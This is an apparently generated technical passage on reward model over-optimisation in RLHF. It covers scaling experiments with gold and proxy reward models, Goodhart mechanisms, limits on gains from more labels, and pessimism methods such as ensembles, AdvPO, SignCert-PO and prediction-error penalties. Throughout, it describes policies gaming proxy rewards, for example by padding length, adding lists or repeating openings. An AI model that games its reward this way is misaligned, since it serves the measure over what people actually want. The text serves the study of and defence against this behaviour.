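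The penalty also has to be strong enough to counter the reward model's errors, and it has to be measured from a reference policy whose responses resemble the labelled data. In the example, with the same reward model and labels, a β of 1.25 improves quality and a β of 0.5 ruins it. Developers usually find a workable β by checking the policy's responses against human judgment or a trusted substitute. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty can't by itself explain how well RLHF has worked.

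## How does over-optimisation change with more optimisation and more labels?

In the worked example with one unfamiliar response in a thousand, true quality rose, peaked and then collapsed as n grew. Gao and colleagues measured this curve on real reward models. They also tested how it changes with reward model size, the number of labels and the optimisation method. Several later studies have copied their setup.

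### The gold-model experiment

Gao and colleagues used the prompts and training recipe of InstructGPT, but replaced the human labellers with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses by always marking the response this gold model scored higher as the preferred one, so the labels contained no random noise. They held back 10% of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n and PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. They shifted and scaled the gold scores so that the starting policy averaged 0 and the scores had a standard deviation of 1.

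One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A 12-million-parameter proxy selected these answers:

| n | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Best-of-10 selects the right answer, but best-of-100 selects a wrong one that the proxy scores much higher. The gold model also makes mistakes, since it scores the pothole above the sponge. Results for a single question are erratic, but averages over many questions form smooth curves.

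### The two curves

Gao and colleagues write the gold reward R as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model and its data, and they differ between the two methods. (This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.) The researchers chose these formulas because they fit the measurements, and did not derive them from a theory.

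The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β). The paper labels its plot of predicted maximum scores α/(2β), which is the peak's position, not its height. The gold reward returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence of the peak.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The gold reward peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, where the policy has gained one standard deviation. Best-of-n reaches that point with about 150 samples. The gain falls back to zero at 16 nats, but reaching that point would take about 24 million samples. Halving β would double the height of the peak and move it to 16 nats.

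The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The formula can't be right for very small d, because it implies an infinite slope at d = 0.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The test of the reinforcement learning formula was weaker, because they chose it after seeing the full runs. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which rises roughly in proportion to d.

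*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reproduced the main trends with open models before testing ensembles in the same setup. The fall in gold reward was hard to observe at feasible values of n, so the paper added 25% label noise to make it visible. Over-optimisation in best-of-n may therefore be mild in ordinary use, where n is small.

### Larger models and stronger penalties

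Larger reward models led to higher gold rewards. For best-of-n, both coefficients, α and β, changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the same α worked for every size, and only β fell as the reward model grew. The main benefit of a larger reward model in reinforcement learning was that the gold reward peaked later and higher.

Policy size had less effect. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher gold reward. Both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward, although Gao and colleagues had thought a larger policy might exploit the proxy's errors sooner. They tested only these two sizes.

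Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty in PPO. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, as stopping the run early would have done. At a given KL divergence from that starting point, penalised policies had higher proxy scores than unpenalised ones but the same gold scores, so the penalty widened the gap between the two scores. They therefore set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments.

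A KL penalty may still help stop optimisation near the peak, but it didn't raise the peak in this experiment. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They could not explain why PPO's built-in limit on each update seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty did.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found more mixed results with a different kind of reward model, a judge that reads two responses and writes a verdict. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on Reddit users' votes for short stories, and used its labels to train judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They then used each judge to train a story-writing policy by online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories and learns from the judge's choices.

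Larger judges generally produced better policies according to the gold judge, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. Over-optimisation still occurred. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's gold rating rose to 803 Elo and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, this 302-point gap means the gold judge would rate a story from the policy at its peak above one from the later policy about 85% of the time.

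The policy that Raychev and colleagues trained with the weakest penalty had the highest gold rating, 1,122 Elo, compared with 357 for the strongest penalty. Even that policy had moved less than one nat, by their approximate measurements. These policies were probably still on the rising part of the curve, where a penalty only holds back improvement.

Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on held-out pairs than judges that gave only a verdict, but the verdict-only judges led to higher peaks in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. Among checkpoints of one reasoning judge, one with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%.

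These rankings depend heavily on the gold judge, which was itself a verdict-only model from the same family as the others. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different model to compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the verdict-only side in 42, too few to show a clear preference. One policy with a high gold rating began 94% of its stories with the same line, a fault that is hard to detect when comparing one pair at a time.

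### Noise or extrapolation?

Researchers often discuss these results in terms of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, describes several mechanisms behind it. Regressional Goodhart occurs when the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, so selecting for a high proxy score also selects for noise. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation leaves the range in which the correlation holds. The paper compares this difference to the one between interpolation and extrapolation.

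Gao and colleagues give a formula for the regressional case. If gold reward X and noise Z are independent and normally distributed with means of zero, responses with a proxy score of c have an average gold reward of

c · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the proxy's errors were simple independent noise, gold reward would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall, as in the earlier example with normally distributed errors. Measured gold reward does fall, so such noise can't be the whole explanation.

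Independent noise could also produce a fall if its tails are heavy enough. Kwa and colleagues proved that extreme selection then brings average quality back to its starting level. However, independent noise can't push quality below that level, whatever its tails, because the errors on good and bad responses come from the same distribution. A better response is therefore always at least as likely as a worse one to exceed any given score. If optimisation leaves a policy worse than it started, the errors must depend on the response.

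*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless for the true goal and strong when it is harmful. It proves that which case occurs depends on the tail of the error's distribution. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends this to errors that depend on the goal.

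In one of their examples, the goal is never negative and averages 1, while the error has a heavy tail and tends to be largest where the goal is lowest. Selecting for a high proxy score then drives the average goal towards zero. With one choice of parameters, responses with a proxy score above 20 have an average goal of about 0.0025. Dependence between the goal and the error isn't enough to cause this, because when the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the average goal keeps rising as selection gets stronger, however strongly they are correlated.

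Gao and colleagues think extremal Goodhart is the main cause of the fall in their experiments. They suggest that a reward model might be trained only on data in which longer answers are better, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. This is the two-feature problem described earlier, and it can arise without noise.

Gao and colleagues also use the two mechanisms to interpret their curves. They suggest that the amount by which α falls below the proxy score's slope measures regressional Goodhart, and that β mostly measures extremal Goodhart. β would then shrink in larger reward models because they extrapolate better. This interpretation is plausible, but they did not vary noise and unfamiliarity separately to test it.

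### Gains from more labels

Gao and colleagues also trained reward models on different numbers of comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000, models of every size did hardly better than chance. Guessing gives a test loss of log 2, or 0.693. The loss was 0.686 after 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 after 8,000. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. It lowered the loss only to 0.684 and didn't change the gold reward after optimisation.

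Above the threshold, more comparisons raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation, and larger reward models generally improved faster. Larger models did not need substantially fewer comparisons than small ones to pass the threshold, but Gao and colleagues say this contradicts some of their other internal results. They could not find a clean formula for how α and β depend on the amount of data.

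They found weak evidence that reward models with the same test loss are equally robust to over-optimisation, whether they reached that loss through larger size or more data. This can't be a general rule, because Raychev and colleagues got worse results when they trained with their more accurate checkpoint.

Other studies also suggest that more labels bring diminishing returns. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. Each doubling of the data raised validation accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, so the eightfold increase raised it by a little over three points. Doubling the size of the reward model raised it by about 1.8 points.

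*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) tested four preference datasets with 30,000 to 200,000 examples and found that using more of a dataset did not improve performance on most tasks. On RewardBench, which may fall outside the training distribution, more data sometimes made the reward model worse. The study suggests that a dataset's composition may matter more than its size. The covariance bound for linear reward models is consistent with this, because adding comparisons similar to existing ones does little to improve the model's estimates in directions where the data rarely vary.

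### A theoretical limit on the gain

Gao and colleagues had no formula for how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, but Aouad and colleagues give one. Their simplified model has a large pool of possible responses, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a given prompt, each response in the pool is a possible answer with probability p, independently of the others. The developer has a KL budget of K and chooses M comparisons without knowing the rewards or the prompt to come. The starting policy doesn't depend on the rewards, so its average reward is μ.

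Any policy's average gain over μ then satisfies

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The part with K limits optimisation and follows from the same entropy inequality that limited the average error under a KL penalty. It also explains why gold reward first rises in proportion to d, the square root of the KL divergence.

The part with M is a limit on information, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. Since the rewards are independent, the labels carry no information about any other response, so the expected reward of an uncompared response is still μ. Choosing one adds nothing to the expected gain, however high a reward model scores it. All of the expected gain must come from choosing among compared responses that also answer the prompt, and there are at most 2pM of these on average.

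The gain therefore can't exceed the average of Z, where Z is the largest value of Rᵢ − μ among those responses, or zero if none is above average. For any positive t, e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t(Rᵢ − μ)) over the same responses. Each term in the sum averages e^(t²σ²/2), so

E(e^(tZ)) ≤ 1 + 2pM · e^(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) · e^(t²σ²/2)

By Jensen's inequality, e^(t·E(Z)) is no larger than the left-hand side. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

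E(Z) ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

The value of t that makes the right-hand side smallest is √(2 · log(1 + 2pM))/σ, which gives the stated limit.

The logarithm makes extra labels much less valuable as their number grows. With p at 0.001:

| Comparisons | Compared responses that fit a prompt (at most, on average) | Limit on gain | KL divergence at which both limits are equal | Equivalent best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
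| 3,000 | 6 | 1.97σ | 1.9 nats | 18 |
| 30,000 | 60 | 2.87σ | 4.1 nats | 165 |
| 300,000 | 600 | 3.58σ | 6.4 nats | 1,630 |
| 3,000,000 | 6,000 | 4.17σ | 8.7 nats | 16,300 |

Increasing the number of labels a hundredfold, from 3,000 to 300,000, raises the limit by a factor of only 1.8. Doubling the limit from 1.97σ would take 1.2 million comparisons. The limit rises slowly because the best of many random draws improves slowly as the number of draws grows. The best of 6 draws from a normal distribution averages 1.27σ above the mean, and the best of 600 averages about 3.1σ.

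Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow with log(pM). A smaller budget wastes information in the labels, while a larger one risks over-optimisation. This is hard to apply in practice because developers cannot directly measure p, a stylised quantity representing how well preference data carry over between prompts.

The limit is an upper bound, so it doesn't explain why gold reward falls after the peak. The proofs that similar gains are achievable use an ideal proxy, which scores each response by its expected reward given the labels. For any policy, the average of those scores equals the average gold reward, so optimising them can't cause over-optimisation. With this proxy, every uncompared response scores μ, and any KL budget above the limit is unnecessary but harmless. Real reward models instead give uncompared responses a wide range of scores, and the policy moves towards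 the high ones.

Those proofs also require a dataset that compares every pair within a set of about √(2M) responses, and they apply only when p√(2M) is at least 4. If p is 0.001, that requires at least 8 million comparisons. The paper therefore doesn't show that the gains in the table are achievable.

### Testing the logarithm

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts, they sampled 600 responses from a fixed language model and paired them into 300 comparisons. They trained each proxy on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. They then applied best-of-n, with n up to 8,192, to 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward along each curve.

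They fitted a + b·f(M) to these peaks for four choices of f. R² measures how much of the variation a fit explains, with 1 as the maximum. For best-of-n with the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, the results were:

| f(M) | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The √(log M) fit had an R² of 0.989 for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy and 0.972 for the largest. Results were similar when Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-n with the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, which they approximated by reweighting the sampled responses. They then repeated the test with labels drawn at random from a Bradley-Terry model, about a third of which differed from the noiseless labels. With these labels, the R² for √(log M) ranged from 0.947 to 0.963 for the two smaller proxies.

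The experiment is good evidence that returns diminish about as fast as a logarithm, but it doesn't determine the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, log M fits about as well as √(log M), and slightly better with noisy labels. The two are hard to tell apart because √(log M) is almost a linear function of log M between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, departing from a straight line by at most about 4% of its range. For the larger proxies with noiseless labels, though, the statistical tests favour √(log M).

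The test also doesn't match the theory, which assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent. None of the responses to the 128 new prompts appeared in any comparison, so under the theory their expected rewards should all be μ and the gain should be zero. The gains that Aouad and colleagues measured came entirely from generalisation between responses, which the independence assumption rules out. The close fit is therefore much stronger evidence for the shape of the curve than for the theory's explanation of it.

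Without independence, the limit on information may not hold either. If the gold reward depended on only a few features, enough comparisons of the right kind would determine their weights accurately. The reward model could then score new responses correctly, and only the KL budget would limit the gain. Real rewards probably lie between these extremes. The gold scores weren't normally distributed for the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, but the formula still fitted well.

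Datasets with more labels also covered more prompts and allowed more training updates. Aouad and colleagues always used 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest dataset covered 2 prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Each update used 600 comparisons, so the smallest dataset allowed one update and the largest allowed 500. Gao and colleagues' repeated passes suggest that extra updates alone would achieve little, but the greater variety of prompts could explain much of the improvement. Developers who collect more labels on the same prompts might see returns diminish sooner.

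The experiment did not use human labels or reinforcement learning, and Aouad and colleagues leave both to future work. Human raters can share biases that more labels would not remove. The experiment scored only samples from the reference policy, whereas reinforcement learning can lead a policy to produce very different responses.

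## Can a reward model's uncertainty be measured and penalised?

If developers knew how wrong each score could be, they could subtract that amount before optimising, an approach called pessimism. The policy then trains on a low estimate of each response's reward, usually a lower confidence bound, which is the bottom of a range that very probably contains the true reward. The theory behind pessimism is strong, but a reliable range is hard to get from a neural network that returns a single number.

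### Why a lower bound helps

Suppose people compare two responses, A and B, with the same baseline response. They compare A with the baseline 1,000 times and B only five times. The Bradley-Terry model gives these estimates, where the lower bound is the estimated lead minus two standard errors:

| Response | Wins | Estimated lead over the baseline | Standard error | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
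| A | 731 of 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| B | 4 of 5 | 1.39 | 1.12 | −0.85 |

A greedy policy chooses B because it maximises the estimate, while a pessimistic policy chooses A because the evidence for B is weak. A response no better than the baseline would still win at least four of five comparisons 19% of the time.

A short argument shows why the pessimistic rule works in general. Suppose the true reward r* of every response lies within u of its score r. Let y* be the best response and ŷ the response with the highest value of r − u. Then

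r*(ŷ) ≥ r(ŷ) − u(ŷ) ≥ r(y*) − u(y*) ≥ r*(y*) − 2u(y*)

The pessimistic choice therefore falls short of the best response by at most 2u(y*), however uncertain the other scores are. For a greedy choice, the same steps give a limit of u(y*) + u(ŷ), where ŷ is now the response with the highest score. The second term can be very large, because a response with an uncertain score is more likely to get an extreme one.

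Zhu and colleagues proved a version of this for linear reward models, using the covariance-norm error bound to set u. They constructed a problem with four possible responses in which the greedy policy's expected reward is at least 0.1 below the best possible, however many comparisons it learns from. With high probability, the pessimistic policy's shortfall on the same problem shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

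The guarantee requires the comparisons to cover the best policy's responses, but not every response. More generally, a pessimistic policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. Huang and colleagues' chi-squared penalty gives a similar guarantee by restricting the policy instead of lowering individual scores.

Pessimism would fix the earlier example in which one response in a thousand is unfamiliar. Subtracting two standard deviations of the error from each score lowers familiar responses by 1 point and unfamiliar ones by 8. Best-of-10,000 would then pick an unfamiliar response about 1% of the time instead of 60%, and average true quality would rise from 0.8 to 3.4. But this requires knowing which responses are unfamiliar and how large their errors tend to be.

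Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be possible to implement their algorithm directly when the reward model is a neural network. They suggest that a penalty for diverging from the reference policy, as in InstructGPT, serves a similar purpose. Other researchers have tried to estimate the uncertainty of each score.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

One approach is to train several reward models on the same labels with different random seeds and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested groups of five. The models in each group started from the same pretrained language model and differed only in the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training data. The study compared three ways to combine their scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

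For example, suppose one model in the ensemble greatly overrates a bad response, while all five agree about a better one:

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 7.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Better | 2.5 from every model | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The mean favours the bad response, and the two conservative rules favour the better one.

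The study used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxy models with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. With 44-million-parameter proxies and best-of-12,500 sampling, ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% over the average single model when the labels had no noise, and by about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Neither conservative rule led to over-optimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

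With PPO, the conservative rules alone reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty (weight 0.01) eliminated it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent over-optimisation, and that larger penalty removed much of the gain in gold reward.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five versions of the T5 language model at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. The versions differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each version five times for each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. The reward models for summarising Reddit posts and for answering as a helpful assistant learned from human comparisons. Those for writing news summaries consistent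 with their articles learned from a general dataset of labels for whether one text follows from another.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. At the largest size, their accuracy averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries and 69.2% on assistant responses, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 percentage points. But on both tasks and at every size, when two models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time.

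Each reward model also scored its own best-of-n picks higher than the other models did. Models that shared its pretraining seed scored the picks somewhat lower, and models with different pretraining scored them much lower. Larger models still showed this gap. During reinforcement learning on Reddit summaries, the reward models' rankings of the policy's responses became less correlated, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the models had different pretraining. The human labels were enough to make the reward models agree on familiar responses, but not on the optimised policy's responses.

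This suggests that an ensemble should include models with different pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of five models that had different pretraining seeds with ensembles of five that shared a seed. They first had to put the models' scores on a common scale, because training on preference pairs lets each model add its own constant to all the scores for a prompt. If one model scored every answer 50 points too low, the lowest score would always come from that model. They added a small training penalty on the square of the sum of the two scores in each pair, which keeps scores centred near zero.

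For best-of-n on Reddit summaries, ensembles whose members had different pretraining beat the starting policy 90% of the time, according to a larger T5 reward model. Ensembles with shared pretraining won 87.3% of the time, and single models 85.3%. These figures are for the largest reward models, with each ensemble's scores averaged. Unlike in the gold-model study, the rule for combining scores made little difference, and the mean was usually the best rule or close to it.

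Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further and exposed more errors in the reward models. The scores given by the larger T5 model fell during optimisation against many single reward models and many ensembles whose members shared pretraining. When the members had different pretraining, the scores fell only for ensembles of the smallest reward models.

### When every model makes the same mistake

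Ensembles with different pretraining still had serious faults. Eisenstein and colleagues compared the outputs of trained policies with the preference data and found several large changes that the ensemble did not prevent:

| Task | In the preference data | After reinforcement learning with the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful assistant | About 8% of responses contained lists, whether preferred or rejected | About 50% contained lists |
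| Reddit summaries | Preferred summaries were slightly longer and copied slightly more | Length doubled, and so did the longest sequence copied from the post |

On the news task, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, probably because a short, vague summary contains fewer claims that could contradict the article. Every model in that ensemble led to the same changes, so disagreement among the models did not reveal the problem.

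The two-feature example shows how models can agree and all be wrong. Its labels fix only the sum of the weights on quality and length, and training leaves their difference at its starting value. Suppose five models start with random weights with a standard deviation of 0.1. After training, their weights on length average about 1, with a standard deviation of 0.07.

The five models therefore score ten units of padding at about 10, with a standard deviation of 0.7. The lowest of the five scores is 9.2 on average, while the true reward is 0. The ensemble's disagreement reflects only how much training results vary with the random seed, which is far less than the range of scores the labels allow.

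Agreement among reward models trained on the same labels is not evidence about anything the labels omit. Different pretraining helps to the extent that it leads the models to generalise differently where the labels give no guidance. But if most language models represent length prominently, and preferred responses are usually longer, models with different seeds will tend to generalise the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between two classes but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimisation can move the policy towards responses that all the models misjudge in the same direction.

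The model used to judge the policies can also share the ensembles' errors. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated the policies with both a larger T5 reward model, trained on the same kind of labels as the ensembles, and PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on their preference data. In the reinforcement learning runs, PaLM 2's judgments showed more over-optimisation than the T5 model's scores, probably because the T5 model shared some of the ensembles' errors.

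Shared errors may also explain why the gold-model study found larger benefits. Randomly flipped labels can cause errors that vary with the seed, and averaging reduces those. But when human raters favour longer answers, every model learns that pattern, so averaging doesn't remove it.

### Uncertainty from the last layer

Ensembles are also expensive, because every model has to score every response during training. Zhang, Ton and colleagues, in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, instead estimate uncertainty from a single reward model's hidden states. For a response with hidden state e, they define

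uncertainty = b · √(eᵀM⁻¹e), with M = λI + the sum of eᵢeᵢᵀ over all labelled responses

Here b is a constant, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small number that ensures M has an inverse. A response's uncertainty is low when many labelled responses have hidden states pointing in a similar direction to its own. If 1,000 labelled responses have the same hidden state, of length one, and all the others have hidden states perpendicular to it, a new response with that same hidden state has an uncertainty of about 0.03b. With only ten such labelled responses, the uncertainty would be about 0.32b. Developers can compute M⁻¹ once and reuse it throughout training.

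Zhang and colleagues prove that this quantity plus a constant bounds the error in the score, assuming the network is infinitely wide and meets a further technical condition. In their test with known gold rewards, the quantity tracked the gap between proxy and gold reward.

However, M is built from individual responses, while comparisons give information only about differences between responses. Suppose half the pairs in the two-feature example have features (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the other half have (0, 5) and (1, 6). Every difference is still (1, 1), so the labels still can't separate quality from length. But both features vary across the individual responses, so the formula gives both a low uncertainty. With 1,000 comparisons, ten units of padding have an uncertainty of 0.07b, which is lower than the 0.12b for three units of quality. A large enough b would keep the bound valid, but b is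 the same for every response, so it can't correct this order. The covariance matrix that Zhu and colleagues use avoids the problem because it is built from differences.

Zhang and colleagues use their estimate in an algorithm called AdvPO. It optimises the policy against the last-layer weights within a confidence region that give it the lowest reward relative to a set of acceptable reference responses. Because the same weights have to apply to every response, AdvPO is less pessimistic than a method that uses the worst-case reward for each response separately.

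Ono and colleagues developed a method that doesn't need the reward model's training data, which developers often lack when they use someone else's reward model. Their algorithm, SignCert-PO, measures how easily a small change to the last-layer weights could move a response from above its group's average score to below it, or the reverse. The size of the smallest such change is

Δ = |score − group average| / distance between the response's hidden state and the group's average hidden state

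The algorithm multiplies each response's update by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets the strength of the correction. Suppose two responses score 2 points above average, one at a distance of 10 and the other at 40. Their values of Δ are 0.2 and 0.05, so with ε at 0.1 their multipliers are 0.5 and −1. Training reinforces the first response half as strongly as usual and makes the second less probable despite its high score.

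Ono and colleagues compared these methods in six settings. They measured how often a gold model preferred the policy's responses to reference responses:

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen 3B | Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7% | 27.3% | 25.2% | 35.6% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
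| No uncertainty correction | 21.0% | 66.9% | 63.6% | 89.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| Ensemble with variance penalty | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.1% | 81.8% | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 69.1% | 90.0% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

The ensemble did worse than uncorrected training in all four summarisation settings. Its three reward models were smaller, to keep the total size comparable, but using larger ones did not help in the Pythia 1B setting. AdvPO was clearly better than uncorrected training in four settings, about equal in one and worse in one.

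On general instructions, uncorrected training made the policy worse than it was at the start. The ensemble and AdvPO mostly prevented that harm but brought little improvement, while SignCert-PO produced a clear improvement with the smaller Qwen model.

Some of the results come from a single training run, and Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings using the gold model, whereas developers would need human judgments to do this in practice. SignCert-PO also needed a KL penalty, because its gold reward collapsed when the penalty was very weak. It compares responses only with others in the same group, so if the whole group drifts into the same unfamiliar style, the distances between responses may be small even though the reward model's training data contained nothing like them.

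### Unfamiliarity as prediction error

Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measure unfamiliarity directly in *From Curiosity to Caution*. "Curiosity" methods in reinforcement learning train a network to predict features of what an agent observes and reward the agent when the prediction is wrong, since large errors suggest that the observation is new. Yu and colleagues reverse this for best-of-n by penalising responses with large prediction errors, and call the method "caution".

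One method trains a small network to predict the reward model's hidden state on ordinary responses from the policy, which requires no human labels. The network should predict well on text like its training data and poorly on unusual text, so when the method scores a new response, it subtracts a multiple of the squared prediction error from the reward.

They tested caution with a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy on questions with known answers, training the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. The table gives the best accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512:

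| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (other reasoning) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the decline. Yu and colleagues report a 15.5% improvement, which is the relative gain from the reward model's accuracy at n = 512 to caution's best accuracy. The gain is 9.6 percentage points when both use n = 512, and 3.3 points when each uses its best n.

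The last column is harder to reconcile with the theory of pessimism. On the two harder tests, the best method was to select the most predictable response and ignore the reward model. The penalty may have helped there mainly by favouring typical answers, with the reward model contributing little or even doing harm.

An example from the GSM8K test is consistent with this. The reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. A short, correct answer to another question rose from 976th to first. Only the correct answer ended in the format the prompt asked for, and Yu and colleagues think this difference probably explains the penalty on the wrong answer. Format is a useful clue to correctness on these questions, but a wrong answer in the right format could look just as familiar.

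Predicting the features of a randomly initialised network gave at most 74.9% accuracy at n = 512, compared with 81.0% for the reward model's features. More accurate predictors did slightly worse than simpler ones. Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because an accurate predictor can also reconstruct the features of unfamiliar text, so prediction error can no longer be used to detect it.

### What pessimism costs

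A policy has to depart from typical responses to improve on them, and all these methods can penalise an unusually good response along with an unusually bad one. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured this cost. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy with different methods, without an explicit KL penalty, and recorded the highest gain in gold reward that each one reached:

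| Method | Peak gain in gold reward |
|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 1.27 |
| Standard reinforcement learning (PPO) | 1.20 |
| Ensemble with variance penalty | 1.00 |
| Behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO) | 0.96 |
| InfoRM | 0.87 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 |
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 |

BSPO discourages the policy from producing out-of-distribution responses. InfoRM changes how the reward model is trained, limiting the information in its features so that it is less likely to learn irrelevant patterns. Both peaked lower than standard training here. In Ono and colleagues' experiments on summaries, BSPO had the highest win rate of any method with Qwen 1.5B, at 78.3%, but reached only 63.1% with Qwen 3B, where uncorrected training reached 89.9%.

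The worst-case reward method is a standard form of distributionally robust optimisation. It assumes that the true rewards could differ from the scores by up to a total of δ and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward. Wang and colleagues instead propose minimising worst-case regret, which is the furthest a policy could fall short of the best policy under any of those possible rewards.

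Suppose two responses score 2 and 1, and δ is 2. If the policy writes the higher-scored response with probability p, its average score is 1 + p. The worst case for its reward puts the whole error on whichever response it writes more often, so its guaranteed reward is

1 + p − 2 · max(p, 1 − p)

This is highest at p = 0.5, so the policy ignores the reward model's ranking completely. Worst-case regret also counts what the policy would lose if the other response turned out to be better or worse than its score. By Wang and colleagues' formula, it is

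2 + max(2 − 2p, 1 − 2(1 − p)) − (1 + p)

This is lowest at p = 0.75, so the policy still gives both responses some probability but favours the one with the higher score. As δ grows, this policy also approaches an even split.

Wang and colleagues set δ without estimating the uncertainty of individual responses. In their best version, δ increases with the KL divergence from the starting policy, because they assume that scores become less reliable as the policy moves away. The method therefore can't distinguish an unfamiliar response with an accurate score from one with a very inaccurate score.

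Ranking the methods by their peak gold reward also puts pessimistic ones at a disadvantage, because the peaks don't reflect whether a method prevents a later collapse. Preventing one matters because a developer who can't see the gold reward may not know when to stop training. Wang and colleagues do also plot gold reward over the whole of training. Their experiment used one small policy and one main proxy, which agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of pairs. A less accurate proxy would leave more errors for pessimism to prevent.

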